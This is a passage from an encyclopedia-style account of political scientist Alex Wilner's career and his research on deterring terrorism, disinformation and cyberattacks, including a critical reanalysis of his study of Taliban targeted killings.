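# Alex Wilner: career and work on deterrence, from terrorism to artificial intelligence

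## Career and the theory of deterrence

Alex Wilner is a Canadian political scientist who studies deterrence, the use of threats to persuade an adversary not to do something. He teaches at Carleton University in Ottawa, as an associate professor in its Norman Paterson School of International Affairs (NPSIA). He is known mainly for arguing that states can deter terrorists. He was already making this argument as a doctoral student in 2008, two years after President George W. Bush had told the US Military Academy that they could not. He has since applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks, foreign interference in elections and artificial intelligence.

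Carleton University, where Alex Wilner is a professor, describes him in his faculty profile as "a leading global scholar of contemporary deterrence theory and practice". The profile also gives a publication record that readers can check: more than three dozen peer-reviewed articles, some in leading journals such as *International Security*, and three books on deterrence.

### Education and posts

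Wilner earned a bachelor's degree in political science and biology at McGill University in Montreal, then a master's and a doctorate in political science at Dalhousie University in Halifax. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland that later hosted him, dates the doctorate to 2008/9 and names Frank Harvey as his supervisor. Dalhousie's *Frank Harvey* page lists deterrence theory and coercive diplomacy among Harvey's research interests. Harvey held that a defender must define the behaviour it will not accept, communicate its commitment to respond, have the means to do so and show the resolve. His influence on Wilner is clear, as the list of prerequisites that Wilner still uses includes all four conditions.

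Wilner was already writing about deterrence before he graduated. In *Global Counterterrorism* (Wilner 2008), a paper for the Canadian Political Science Association's annual conference, he argued that a terrorist group is an organization of leaders, recruiters, financiers and bomb-makers, most of whom have something to lose.

From Halifax, Wilner moved to ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, for postdoctoral work at its Center for Security Studies. An article of his that cites correspondence from August and September 2009 lists him as a senior researcher there. He also taught a course on terrorism and radicalization at the University of Zurich. He and Andreas Wenger, the center's director, co-edited *Deterring Terrorism* (2012).

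During his Zurich years, Wilner spent a summer at START, working with the consortium's Special Projects Division on a research platform about influencing violent extremist organizations. One proposal concerned the effect of targeted killings and drone strikes on militants' behaviour. The division's head held that post from September 2011 to August 2014, according to his curriculum vitae (Ackerman, 2023), so Wilner's visit probably fell in 2012, 2013 or 2014.

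Wilner then returned to Canada. The author's note to his book on terrorism, *Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015), lists him as a visiting fellow and lecturer at the University of Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs. In 2014 and 2015 he worked at Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's laboratory for strategic foresight, which uses structured methods to work out several plausible futures and plan for them. He joined through a scheme for recruiting policy leaders and was a principal author of a report on the future of Asia, according to *The Practical Certificate in Strategic Foresight*, Carleton University's page for a workshop he now teaches. He joined NPSIA as an assistant professor in 2015 and later received tenure. He has also been a Munk Senior Fellow at the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank separate from the Munk School.

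### Work at Carleton

Wilner directs Carleton University's Infrastructure Protection and International Security (IPIS) program, which offers a master's degree and a graduate diploma. The program covers critical infrastructure, meaning the energy, transport and communications systems that a country cannot do without. Carleton's *About IPIS* describes the program as a mix of infrastructure engineering, risk assessment and the geopolitics of security policy.

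According to Carleton University's current calendar, the master's degree normally takes ten half-credit courses. Three are compulsory and cover the protection and management of critical infrastructure and the assessment of risks to it. Three more come from a policy list that includes terrorism, arms control, intelligence and national security law. Two come from a technical list that includes aviation security, fire safety, cybersecurity and the effects of explosions on buildings. Students choose the last two more freely.

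The program's engineering component has shrunk. Carleton University's 2025–26 calendar listed a required course in engineering principles and an engineering master's, though the program had stopped admitting students to the master's. The current calendar lists neither the course nor the degree.

As director, Wilner sits on the committee that administers the program. Under the calendar, the director or a graduate supervisor also decides whether a student may do a research project and which engineer may supervise it.

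He also chairs a specialization in cybersecurity, which Carleton University's *Cybersecurity Collaborative Specialization (CS)* announced for the fall of 2023. It is an addition to a master's degree, open to students in his own infrastructure program, NPSIA, computer science, information technology, and systems and computer engineering. Infrastructure students take a year-long course on the science and social science of cybersecurity plus one elective. Wilner teaches courses on terrorism and radicalization, intelligence, and foresight, as well as a final-year project course on Canadian security policy. His *Director's Message* lists Public Safety Canada and FINTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, among the project course's past partners. Carleton gave him a graduate mentoring award in 2023.

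Wilner co-directs Triple Helix, a network that joins NPSIA, the Canadian Global Affairs Institute and industry to study how new technologies affect defence. Much of its agenda concerns the "connected battlespace", in which forces share data across a common network, and what Canada needs to fight alongside allies who are building one. The network also publishes policy papers, including Lloyd (2025), *The Impact of Canada's Cybersecurity Certification Program on Defence and Canadian Industry*. The Government of Canada's *Triple Helix* record lists a $750,000 agreement from the Department of National Defence, running from June 14, 2023 to September 30, 2026. (All sums here are in Canadian dollars.) The formal recipient is the Canadian Global Affairs Institute, though Carleton lists the grant among Wilner's awards.

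Carleton says Wilner has received over $2.2 million in research funding since 2015. A good part of it comes from National Defence, which has funded several of his projects on AI and whose policy he writes about. The federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council and the province of Ontario have funded his work on cyber deterrence, and a grant from the research funder Mitacs supported work on emerging technology and Canadian defence policy.

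That department also sends staff to Wilner for training in foresight. Since 2017 he has trained over 1,400 Canadian public servants at National Defence, Global Affairs Canada, Natural Resources Canada, the intelligence community and elsewhere. His two-day workshop teaches participants to scan for early signs of change, map how the parts of a system influence one another, build scenarios, and test the assumptions behind a plan. The 1,400 figure counts attendance and doesn't show whether participants then made better policy. In *Canada's emerging foresight landscape*, Wilner and Roy (2020) found that the government's new foresight units had trouble measuring outcomes as opposed to output.

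### How deterrence works

Deterrence involves at least a challenger, who is considering some action, and a defender, who wants to prevent it. In his 2024 chapter for Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart's *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, Wilner describes the defender's task as altering the challenger's calculation of costs and benefits. In compellence, the defender uses the same means to make the challenger do something it would otherwise not do. A threat meant to stop a state from invading its neighbour is deterrence, and a threat meant to make it withdraw after invading is compellence. Coercion includes both.

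Deterrence always leaves the challenger a choice. A state that destroys an armed group has not deterred it, because the group can no longer decide anything. The distinction matters when attacks decline after a military campaign. The attackers may have changed their minds, or there may be fewer of them, and only a change of mind counts as deterrence.

Successful deterrence is also hard to see. Thomas Schelling, the economist who supplied much of the field's vocabulary, noted that giving in to a compellent threat is much more visible than doing nothing in response to a deterrent one. Wilner quoted him in 2008 and conceded the difficulty. Even if one could establish that an attack had failed to happen, one would struggle to show that the defender's threat was the reason.

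The 2024 chapter lists five prerequisites for deterrence. One is that the challenger must be rational enough to change its behaviour in response to a threat. A challenger can hold values the defender finds appalling and still respond to consequences, but the defender may misjudge what that response will be. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, critics of deterrence theory, pointed out that equally rational actors may weigh the same prospect differently, some trying to limit their losses and others to maximize their gains.

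The two sides must also share some preference for non-violence, because a threat cannot deter if all they have in common is a desire to hurt each other. Reassurance matters because a deterrent threat includes a promise not to punish an adversary who holds back. Wilner noticed early that the campaign against al-Qaeda was weak on reassurance. The United States had vowed to crush the group, so its leaders had little reason to believe that the United States would stop pursuing them if they stopped their attacks.

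To be deterred, a challenger has to hear the threat and know what would trigger it. Wilner's 2008 example is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, which seized Israeli soldiers on the border in 2006. Israel responded with a month-long war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he had not seen even a 1% chance of a war on that scale, and that Hezbollah would not have acted had it known. Wilner concluded that Israel had moved its red lines without telling Hezbollah. Nasrallah's statement supports this argument but may not be reliable, since a leader who has to answer for a ruinous war has his own reasons to claim surprise.

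The defender must be seen as capable of carrying out its threat and have the resolve to do so. Coercion also works best against a known adversary, because a defender who cannot tell who attacked does not know whom to punish. This is a standing problem in cyberspace.

Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm something the challenger values, as each superpower did with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Deterrence by denial works by convincing the challenger that the attack will fail or gain too little. The political scientist Glenn Snyder, who distinguished the two in 1961, also separated denial from defence, which limits the damage once deterrence has failed. In practice a single measure often serves both purposes, and Wilner allowed that the line between them is very thin in counterterrorism. After airports tightened their screening, plotters in 2006 planned to bring down airliners with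 liquid explosives. Wilner left open whether the screening had influenced the plotters or only changed their method.

Wilner introduced the remaining form, deterrence by delegitimization, in 2011. It undermines the beliefs or norms that an adversary uses to justify an attack. His standard example is suicide bombing. Islamic law largely treats suicide as a sin, so a group such as al-Qaeda has to argue that its bombers are an exception, and opponents can challenge that argument.

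### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers, using a formula that is not Wilner's own, shows how the forms of deterrence differ. Suppose a challenger values a successful attack at 100 and being punished at −80. It thinks an attack has a 0.6 chance of succeeding and a 0.5 chance of being punished. The attack is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.5 × 80, or +20. If not attacking is worth 0, the challenger attacks. Each form of deterrence can reverse that decision by changing a different number.

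| Situation | Expected gain | Expected punishment | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new threat | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | +20 |
| Punishment: the harm rises to 140 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.5 × 140 = 70 | −10 |
| Denial: the chance of success falls to 0.3 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | −10 |
| Delegitimization: the worth of success falls to 50 | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | −10 |

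The delegitimization row reflects a judgment that an attack is worth less to a group whose own audience regards it as murder. Wilner's texts are less specific. His 2011 definition is about lowering the challenger's probability of achieving its goals, while the 2024 chapter treats the loss of followers as a cost to the group. Either reading would change a different number, and the challenger could still end up at −10.

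The arithmetic also reflects most of the prerequisites. All the numbers are the challenger's estimates, so a punishment that the defender prepares in secret changes none of them. Anonymity does more harm because it lowers the expected punishment. If the challenger believes it has only a 0.1 chance of being found out and punished, the heavier punishment of 140 has an expected value of 14 instead of 70, and attacking is worth +46.

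A failure of reassurance lowers the value of not attacking. If the challenger expects the same 0.5 chance of losing 140 whether it attacks or not, restraint is worth −70. Attacking, at −10, is then the better option, and a heavier punishment would not help because it would lower both figures equally. The political scientist Gary Schaub argued that restraint can also hurt the challenger for other reasons. A group that loses recruits worth 15 whenever it is idle will also prefer attacking, at −10.

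Wilner takes from Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, two defenders of rational deterrence theory, the general rule that an opponent will hold back if the expected punishment exceeds the gain. They added that some conceivable punishment would deter, though perhaps no feasible one. Wilner uses this to distinguish a failure of deterrence in practice from a failure of the theory. The distinction is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can explain a failed threat afterward by saying the punishment was too small or the prize too large. A real test needs a measure, independent of the outcome, of what the opponent valued and expected.

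### The waves of research

Scholars divide the study of deterrence into waves, which the 2024 chapter summarizes. The first came at the start of the Cold War, as strategists worked out what nuclear weapons were for. By the 1950s, scholars in a second wave had introduced game theory and most of the terms explained above. In the third wave, from the mid-1970s, scholars tested those ideas against historical cases and took more interest in psychology and conventional weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, deterrence scholars had little to work on for a decade.

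The attacks of September 11, 2001 set off a fourth wave of deterrence theory within a few years. Wilner's early work is part of this wave, which applied the theory to terrorists, insurgents, pirates, cybercriminals and "rogue" states. The attacks had at first seemed to show that deterrence no longer worked, because men who wanted to die had struck the strongest military power in the world.

In 2020 Tim Sweijs and Frans Osinga suggested that a fifth wave had begun, concerned with new technologies and coercion across every domain from space to cyberspace. Carleton's profile credits Wilner with shaping both the fourth and fifth waves, but Wilner himself writes that whether and how deterrence research has entered a fifth wave "is still up for debate".

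## Deterring terrorists: the Afghanistan study and two books

Wilner's early work responded to the view that threats do not work on terrorists, which was close to official doctrine in Washington after September 2001. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 held that traditional deterrence would fail against an enemy whose main protection was statelessness. In *Deterring Rational Fanatics*, Wilner sorts the sceptics' case into five arguments. First, religious duty overrides calculation. Second, fanatics do not fear punishment and may welcome retaliation because it rallies supporters. Third, their aims are so sweeping that no compromise would satisfy them. Fourth, they rarely hold territory that a state could threaten. Fifth, al-Qaeda attacked the United States despite knowing about its army and nuclear arsenal.

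His answer, already central to his 2008 conference paper, is that threats may not deter a suicide bomber but can still influence the organization behind him. Wilner thought financiers might be the easiest to influence, since they are probably the organization's least fanatical members and have the most to lose. A government that shelters terrorists can lose power, as the Taliban did in 2001. He conceded that the threat of losing power is weak where no government controls the territory, as in Somalia. He developed the argument in *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011), which won the *Journal of Strategic Studies*' Amos Perlmutter Prize for 2010, according to the Macdonald-Laurier Institute.

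Wilner also argues that deterrence did not fail in 2001, because the United States had not tried it. Bin Laden had watched Western forces leave Lebanon and Somalia after attacks, and had seen no American response to the bombing of the USS Cole in 2000. Abu al-Walid al-Masri, an al-Qaeda theorist, later denounced him for misjudging American power and losing the movement's Afghan refuge. This criticism is decent evidence that some people in al-Qaeda cared about such losses. It is weaker evidence about bin Laden himself, since a leader who wanted to provoke a war would have taken a stronger threat as encouragement.

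Others had argued before Wilner that terrorism could be deterred. In *Deterring Terrorism: It Can Be Done* (2005/06), Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva addressed the objections that terrorists are irrational, too committed to sway and impossible to find, arguing that each was either false or did not rule out deterrence. They supported their argument with a case study of the southern Philippines. Wilner complained that much of the literature on deterring terrorism described how deterrence might work without measuring whether it did.

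### Four strikes in Afghanistan

In *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, Wilner (2010) set out to measure the effects of targeted killings, which are precision strikes by a state on chosen members of an armed group, usually leaders. He picked four strikes on Taliban leaders: Mullah Dadullah on May 12, 2007, Mullah Mahmud Baluch on June 9, Qari Faiz Mohammad on July 23, and Mullah Abdul Matin on February 18, 2008.

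Dadullah was the Taliban's most senior commander inside Afghanistan. In March 2007 the Afghan government freed his brother Mansoor and four other Taliban in exchange for a kidnapped Italian journalist. An American signals intelligence unit tracked Mansoor to Quetta, in Pakistan, then followed both brothers back into Afghanistan. British and Afghan special forces stormed a compound in Helmand and killed Dadullah.

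For each strike, Wilner listed every violent act he could find in the two or three weeks before and after it, with longer periods for more senior men. He used public material from NATO, governments and the press, plus daily security reports that private firms and the Afghanistan NGO Safety Office did not normally release. He recorded the type of attack, its target, its casualties and whether it succeeded. He ranked suicide bombing as the Taliban's most effective tactic and the hardest to organize, followed by improvised bombs, then small arms and rockets, which were the easiest to use and the least effective.

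| All four strikes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide bombings | 43 | 29 |
| Suicide bombings that failed | 18 (42%) | 14 (48%) |
| Improvised bombs | 109 | 116 |
| Improvised bombs that failed | 21 (19%) | 39 (34%) |
| Small-arms and rocket attacks | 180 | 207 |
| All three types together | 332 | 352 |
| Suicide bombings on "soft" targets, where the target is known | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |

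Violence rose by 6%, contrary to what the literature on targeted killing predicts. Wilner acknowledged this and pointed out that Mohammed Hafez and Joseph Hatfield had found no significant effect on the rate of Palestinian violence from Israel's killings. He argued that the total was the wrong measure and that the Taliban had lost "professionalism". They used their best tactic a third less often, their bombs failed more often, and a larger share of their suicide bombers chose soft targets, such as officials and civilians, over soldiers.

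Only the rise in bomb failures is clearly distinguishable from chance. On a standard significance test, which Wilner did not report, a rise this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The probability is roughly one in eight for the fall in suicide bombings and about one in three for the shift to soft targets. The test treats each attack as independent. If attacks come in clusters, as they often do, the true probabilities are higher.

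Wilner also published separate figures for Dadullah. Subtracting them from the totals gives the other three cases combined, and the picture changes.

| | Dadullah: before | Dadullah: after | Other three: before | Other three: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide bombings | 17 | 12 | 26 | 17 |
| Suicide bombings that succeeded | 8 (47%) | 9 (75%) | 17 (65%) | 6 (35%) |
| Known soft targets | 2 of 13 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 9 |
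| Small-arms and rocket attacks | 41 | 75 | 139 | 132 |

(In his text, Wilner has suicide bombings rising after Dadullah's death. His charts give a fall from 17 to 12, and the table follows the charts.)

The whole shift to soft targets comes from the Dadullah case. In the other three cases, known soft targets fell from four to none. Wilner noticed that suicide bombers succeeded more often after Dadullah's death and reasonably attributed this to their easier targets. But by the same reasoning, the bombers' lower success rate in the other three cases may have had nothing to do with skill, because their known targets got harder.

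Even in Dadullah's case, the Taliban may have chosen soft targets for reasons other than weakness. Two of the attacks that followed his death were on Asadullah Khalid, the governor of Kandahar, and on his official residence. Khalid had told reporters that Dadullah's death was a huge loss for the Taliban. Wilner suggests *badal*, the Pashtun custom of revenge, as a possible reason for the general surge in violence. Revenge would explain these two attacks at least as well as a shortage of skilled bombers would.

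Wilner also classified the Afghan police inconsistently. After Dadullah's death, the share of small-arms attacks aimed at the police rose from 10 of 41 to 31 of 75, which Wilner interpreted as a shift to the easiest armed opponent. But he counted the police as a hard target in his analysis of suicide bombings. By that definition, the share of small-arms attacks on hard targets rose from 71% to 87%.

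The rise in bomb failures is the strongest remaining result, but the study's design makes it hard to say what caused it. Wilner assumed that the weeks before and after a strike were alike in most respects except for the strike. But he also reported more than 200 targeted strikes in Afghanistan since 2006, over one a week on average, so the "before" weeks almost certainly included strikes too. He had no comparison periods in which nobody of note died. If he used the three-week period for Dadullah, as Dadullah's rank suggests, its last week was also part of the "before" period for Baluch. Fighting in Afghanistan usually picks up in spring, which might account for much of the surge after mid-May. A change in how coalition troops searched for bombs would also have appeared in the data as Taliban failure. The records are also incomplete, and Wilner could not establish the target of 23 of the 72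 suicide bombings.

Wilner allowed for some of this. He claimed only a short-term effect, studied a single country to hold national conditions steady, and asked for comparisons with other wars.

### Deterrence or the loss of a leader

Killing a leader deprives the group of his skills and may also frighten its remaining members, but only the fear can deter them. Wilner proposed to distinguish the two effects by using the success rate of attacks to measure capability, and the type of attack and choice of target to measure motivation.

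Wilner's own explanation for the change in tactics, however, is about capability. He wrote that the Taliban turned to simpler attacks because these needed less expertise, energy and time. Losing the ability to organize a suicide bombing is different from deciding against one. To isolate deterrence, a researcher would want to find commanders who still had their bomb-makers but held back anyway, and counts of attacks cannot identify them.

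His better evidence is about what the leaders did. The journalist Syed Saleem Shahzad reported that after Dadullah's death the Taliban leadership left four southern provinces and sat idle in Quetta for several weeks. A month after the strike, Mullah Omar, the movement's head, barred members of the central command from working in the south because they were too likely to die there. He passed military planning down to district commanders and discouraged personality cults like Dadullah's. The leaders were plainly responding to a threat, but they responded by staying out of Helmand, and the war went on without them. Small-arms attacks nearly doubled.

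Wilner adds that the Taliban tortured and beheaded suspected spies, and that Omar promoted Mansoor to his brother's post and then sacked him. These events suggest an organization under strain, but they don't show that anyone chose to fight less.

The article's most convincing case of deterrence comes from the West Bank. Israel gave the Palestinian Authority lists of the men it was hunting, and the Authority warned them. An Israeli reporter who followed some of them in 2007 found that taxis would not carry them and fathers would not let their daughters marry them. Israel then offered an amnesty to those who handed in their weapons, renounced terrorism and accepted surveillance. Hundreds took it. Israel had combined its threat with a promise to stop hunting the men who complied. Taliban commanders received no such offer. A coalition spokesman said that amnesties were for less committed fighters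 and that the plan was to get rid of the top tier. The coalition's "most wanted" campaign, with up to 300,000 posters and rewards of US$20,000 to US$200,000, began in October 2007, when three of the four men Wilner studied were already dead.

### The two books

*Deterring Terrorism* (2012), which Wenger and Wilner edited, grew out of a 2009 conference and covers far more than the killing of leaders. The first part discusses which ideas from deterrence theory carry over to terrorism. The second applies them to cases including Iraq, Israel, Iran and Libya, and to chemical and radiological attacks. The editors also wanted to find ways to measure success, according to a description published by the Macdonald-Laurier Institute.

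Terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction may be easier to deter. Wilner argued in 2008 that a terrorist group would probably need a government's help to get such a weapon, and a government has territory that others can threaten. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, President Bush warned that he would hold the country fully accountable if it passed nuclear material to terrorists.

Joshua Sinai, reviewing the volume in *Perspectives on Terrorism*, called it a first step in building a theoretical literature and noted that its editors described it the same way. M. O'Gara of Rocky Mountain College recommended it and liked the contributors' restraint in presenting deterrence as one policy among many.

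*Deterring Rational Fanatics* (2015) sets out Wilner's position in full. Two chapters explain deterrence theory and apply it to each part of a terrorist organization, from foot soldiers to financiers. In a third, he weighs the arguments over targeted killing, including the risk that a dead leader becomes a martyr who attracts recruits. His evidence, however, is the same four strikes. He concludes from them that the killings coerced the Taliban and changed their behaviour, and more broadly that some terrorism can be deterred even if deterring all of it may be impossible. The broader conclusion is modest enough that the Israeli amnesty would support it without the Afghan data, but the claim about targeted killing depends on those data.

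Thomas Rid of King's College London found the empirical work convincing. Kwan-Lamar Blount-Hill, reviewing the book for *Security Journal* in 2016, admired the before-and-after method and thought it a dramatic improvement on earlier work, which had fitted explanations to events without testing them. But he thought the findings arguably contradict the hypothesis, because violence went up and he could not see why the United States would prefer attacks on Afghan civilians to attacks on its own well-defended troops.

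Wilner's text contains a partial reply, which is that the kind of violence matters as well as the amount, and a group forced to fall back on its second choice is worse off. This is a good argument that the strikes hurt the Taliban, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the coalition was not trying to get the Taliban to shoot at policemen.

Other critics object that a state cannot set out to destroy a group and deter it at the same time. In *Fencing in Warfare*, Wilner gives two answers. The state can threaten people around the group whom it has not sworn to destroy. It can also practise "intra-war deterrence", in which it fights an enemy while deterring particular kinds of attack. Israel and Hezbollah had something like this in the 1990s, when the group largely attacked soldiers in Lebanon and along its border rather than civilians inside Israel. The second answer is sound,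 but it requires the state to hold some punishment in reserve, and a state that is already trying to kill every commander it can find has little left to threaten.

### Later research on killing leaders

Much of the later research asks whether groups survive the loss of their leaders. *Leadership Targeting* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021) discusses the most extensive study, a 2019 book by the political scientist Jenna Jordan. She assembled over 1,000 cases in which 180 groups lost leaders to death or arrest. Groups with a bureaucracy, popular support and a strong ideology tended to survive, and Jordan concluded that targeting leaders has mixed results and often backfires. Bryan Price and Patrick Johnston, using their own data, have been more optimistic.

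Craig Whiteside, one of the reviewers, thinks the clearest case of a killing that backfired is that of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, who died in an American strike in June 2006. His death let the group replace a controversial foreigner with a low-profile Iraqi and set succession rules that tied authority to the post rather than the man. Wilner had counted Zarqawi among the successfully targeted leaders in 2008 and described his group as a shell of what it had been two years earlier, but its successor declared a caliphate in 2014.

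A strike can disrupt a group in the short run and leave it better organized in the long run, so none of this contradicts a finding about bomb failures over two or three weeks. Omar's new rules look a lot like the reforms in Iraq. Megan Stewart, another reviewer, argues that the resilient groups in Jordan's data are insurgencies that use terrorism. The Taliban, who returned to power in 2021, fit that description.

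The idea that states can deter terrorists by other means has firmer support. In *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence by Denial*, Kirchofer credits Israel with considerable but incomplete success against Fatah and then Hamas, mainly by making attacks less likely to succeed.

### Legal and ethical objections

Killing a named person without trial is lawful only if he is a legitimate target in an armed conflict or the state is acting in self-defence, and people disagree about when either condition applies. After an American drone killed an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen in 2002, a UN report called the strike a clear case of extrajudicial killing. Defenders of such killings cite the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and the rule that soldiers may kill enemy combatants by surprise. Canada's military manual prohibits assassination but permits a sudden attack on a combatant. Terrorists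 do not fit neatly into the category of combatant because they wear no uniform and live among civilians. In *Targeted Killing*, a history of American and Israeli practice, Markus Gunneflo argues that law shaped the policy "from the outset". Rascoff (2014), in *Counterterrorism and New Deterrence*, found that lawyers and judges had largely missed the broader return of deterrence to counterterrorism.

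The moral objections apply whether or not the tactic works. Alan Dershowitz, the American lawyer, observed that those who order a killing act as prosecutor, judge and jury, with no appeal. Naomi Chazan, an Israeli political scientist, called the practice morally indefensible even if effective. In *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, Fisher (2007) extended the concern to deterrence generally, arguing that deterring the various parts of a terrorist organization would push the United States into policies that conflict with its core values.

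Wilner reports the dispute at some length in the 2010 article. He asks whether a state may target only those about to attack, or also financiers, clerics who justify the violence and community leaders, but he treats this question, the hardest part of the dispute, as outside the article's scope. His own theory makes the question more pressing, because he recommends looking for something to threaten in each of these groups.

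## Denial, delegitimization and cyberattacks

Threats of retaliation work poorly against people who hide or expect to die anyway, and much of Wilner's work since 2011 concerns two forms of deterrence that do not depend on them, delegitimization and denial. He proposed delegitimization himself. Denial is decades older, but he and Andreas Wenger thought scholars had neglected it.

### Challenging al-Qaeda's story

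Wilner developed delegitimization further with Jerry Mark Long. In their 2014 *International Security* article, *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, they traced al-Qaeda's ability to recruit to its "metanarrative", an overarching story into which followers fit both history and the news. The story gave followers an identity and made the group's killing look acceptable to a wider public.

Long and Wilner wanted al-Qaeda's opponents to attack this story using the same religious reasoning, language and cultural references as the group. They expected this to restrain potential recruits, who might decide that the violence was unjustified, and leaders, who might fear that supporters would desert them or turn against them.

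The leader's case is recognizably deterrence, since he still wants to attack but thinks he would lose too much. The recruit has changed his mind about what is right, and nobody has threatened him. Wilner counts both cases as deterrence because the leader and the recruit each still have a choice and weigh what they would gain against what they would lose. That standard is much broader than the usual meaning of deterrence, since it would also count a persuasive sermon as a deterrent.

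John Sawyer, a contributor to Wilner and Wenger's later book on denial, takes a narrower view. He regards efforts to discredit an ideology or a whole organization as part of the offensive against it, whereas efforts to discredit a particular behaviour, such as killing civilians, can influence what the group does next. Accusing al-Qaeda of perverting Islamic doctrine shrinks its pool of recruits, while publicizing the number of Muslims it has killed presses it to be less indiscriminate. Sawyer admits that the two are hard to separate in practice, but the distinction is still useful because it brings back reassurance. A group has a reason to spare civilians if doing so can regain it some tolerance, but not if its opponents will condemn it regardless.

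Other scholars doubt that delegitimization is a separate form of deterrence. Christina van Kuijck treats it as denial because it takes away an adversary's potential support, and Janice Gross Stein and Ron Levi also classify it as denial. Tim Sweijs and Samuel Zilincik write of social and psychological costs, which makes it closer to punishment. In his 2024 chapter for Ouellet and colleagues, Wilner concedes that the concept is "still rather fuzzy" and takes the disagreement as a sign of a growing field. The disagreement also makes the idea harder to test, because a researcher who sees lost support as a failed objective will look for different evidence from one who sees it as a penalty.

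There is little evidence on delegitimization so far. Wilner's chapter names only three empirical studies, and one of them is his own article with Long, a qualitative study of al-Qaeda alone. Al-Qaeda was a favourable case because it took care to justify itself in religious terms. Delegitimization needs an audience that finds brutality repellent, but the Islamic State, which declared its caliphate as the article appeared, filmed its executions and still attracted thousands of foreign recruits.

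### Information campaigns

In the 2024 chapter, Wilner extends the idea to states and groups that spread disinformation, an exercise he calls speculative. He begins with international norms, which could make some kinds of manipulation shameful and mark the point at which punishment would follow. He suggests that Canada should start with like-minded states and build on rules they already accept, such as the ban on targeting civilians, before seeking a formal agreement.

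He also proposes discrediting the people behind a campaign. A government might publicize the offshore wealth of an autocrat who claims to oppose corruption, or ridicule a regime that invokes democratic principles at home while undermining them abroad. Wilner draws here on Ofek Riemer's research into Israel's public release of intelligence, which Riemer describes as a way to damage an opponent without force.

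The United States tried something similar before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, releasing intelligence almost daily, including a warning that Russia might fabricate a video of an attack as a pretext for war. Wilner (2022), in a paper for the Canadian Global Affairs Institute, quotes Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, on the purpose: "We are trying to stop a war." The disclosures did not achieve that, since Russia invaded less than two weeks after he spoke, but they may have spoiled particular pretexts.

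Wilner's last proposal is to make the defender's society harder to fool. His example, from Cees van Doorn and Theo Brinkel, is the Dutch trial over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which was destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people aboard. The trial opened in 2020, and van Doorn and Brinkel argue that each detail disclosed in court discredited the alternative accounts that Russian actors had spread. The disclosures may well have helped the Dutch public, but showing deterrence would require evidence that Russian officials expected their next false story to fail and therefore did not spread it. Wilner himself describes this kind of resilience as denying the aggressor the value of the tactic, so a separate name for it seems unnecessary.

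### Denial and defence

Wilner and Wenger edited *Deterrence by Denial* (Cambria Press, 2021) to develop a theory that Cold War strategists had left unfinished. Those strategists focused on deterrence by punishment because they were mainly concerned with nuclear weapons, and no defender could credibly promise to block the effects of those weapons.

By Wilner's test of choice, denial differs from defence because the attacker decides not to act. A plotter who hears about a guard and stays at home has been deterred, whereas a bomber whom the guard catches at the gate has been defeated. Attackers must therefore know about a defence to be deterred by it, although a hidden one can still stop an attack. When Canada announced new sensors for NORAD, the joint Canadian-American air defence command, Wilner advised the government to demonstrate them through open tests, speeches and joint displays, without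 revealing sensitive technology.

So the objection fails as a matter of definition, but it is harder to answer with evidence. Suppose attackers attempt 100 attacks a year and 60 succeed. If new defences reduce successes to 30 while attempts stay at 100, they have stopped more attacks without deterring any. If attempts fall to 50, of which 15 succeed, deterrence may explain the drop in attempts, but so could arrests or a move to softer targets elsewhere.

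Richard Marsh, who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found this problem in its case studies. Dima Adamsky's chapter describes how Israel came to rely more on missile and civil defence as its punitive operations lost their effect. Marsh objected that Adamsky never connects those defences to an enemy's decision to abandon an attack. He had the same complaint about Jonathan Trexel's chapter on Japanese missile defence and North Korea. He also thought that James Wirtz, by treating deterrence as a subset of defence, had blurred the distinction the editors wanted to clarify.

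Marsh preferred the two chapters that were most critical of the concept. In one of them, Sawyer argues that denial lacks the "if you do this, I will do that" structure of a deterrent threat. A locked door is locked whatever the intruder does, so Sawyer would call its effect "dissuasion by denial". This is right about locks and walls, but some denial is conditional. Before the 2022 invasion, Western governments told Russia that they would help Ukraine repel an attack, which was a promise to make the attack fail if it came. (Russia attacked anyway.)

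Marsh called the book a timely contribution but thought it would be of little value to officials trying to turn theory into plans. He wrote that the contributors had no common vocabulary and often left unclear who was deterring whom from what. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* similarly criticizes the wider literature, arguing that denial overlaps with punishment and that scholars have done too little to identify the conditions under which denial works.

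Wilner has been more confident. In August 2022, six months into the war, he described Western arms for Ukraine as an active campaign of denial, meant to convince Russia that it would lose more than it could gain by fighting on. He saw the same logic in Taiwan's "porcupine" strategy of making itself too difficult to invade, and in China's efforts to keep American forces out of the western Pacific. In Ukraine, denial is hard to separate from defence. When Ukrainian troops stopped a Russian advance, that was defence, and it counted as denial only to the extent that it changed what Moscow thought it could achieve.

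### Deterrence in cyberspace

Many of these difficulties are worse in cyberspace, where attackers are often anonymous. Defenders also have reason to be secretive, because showing an adversary how they could break into its network reveals what it needs to repair. Most attacks are too small to justify a serious response. A government could not retaliate for every stolen password, but ignoring them all would teach attackers that such thefts are safe.

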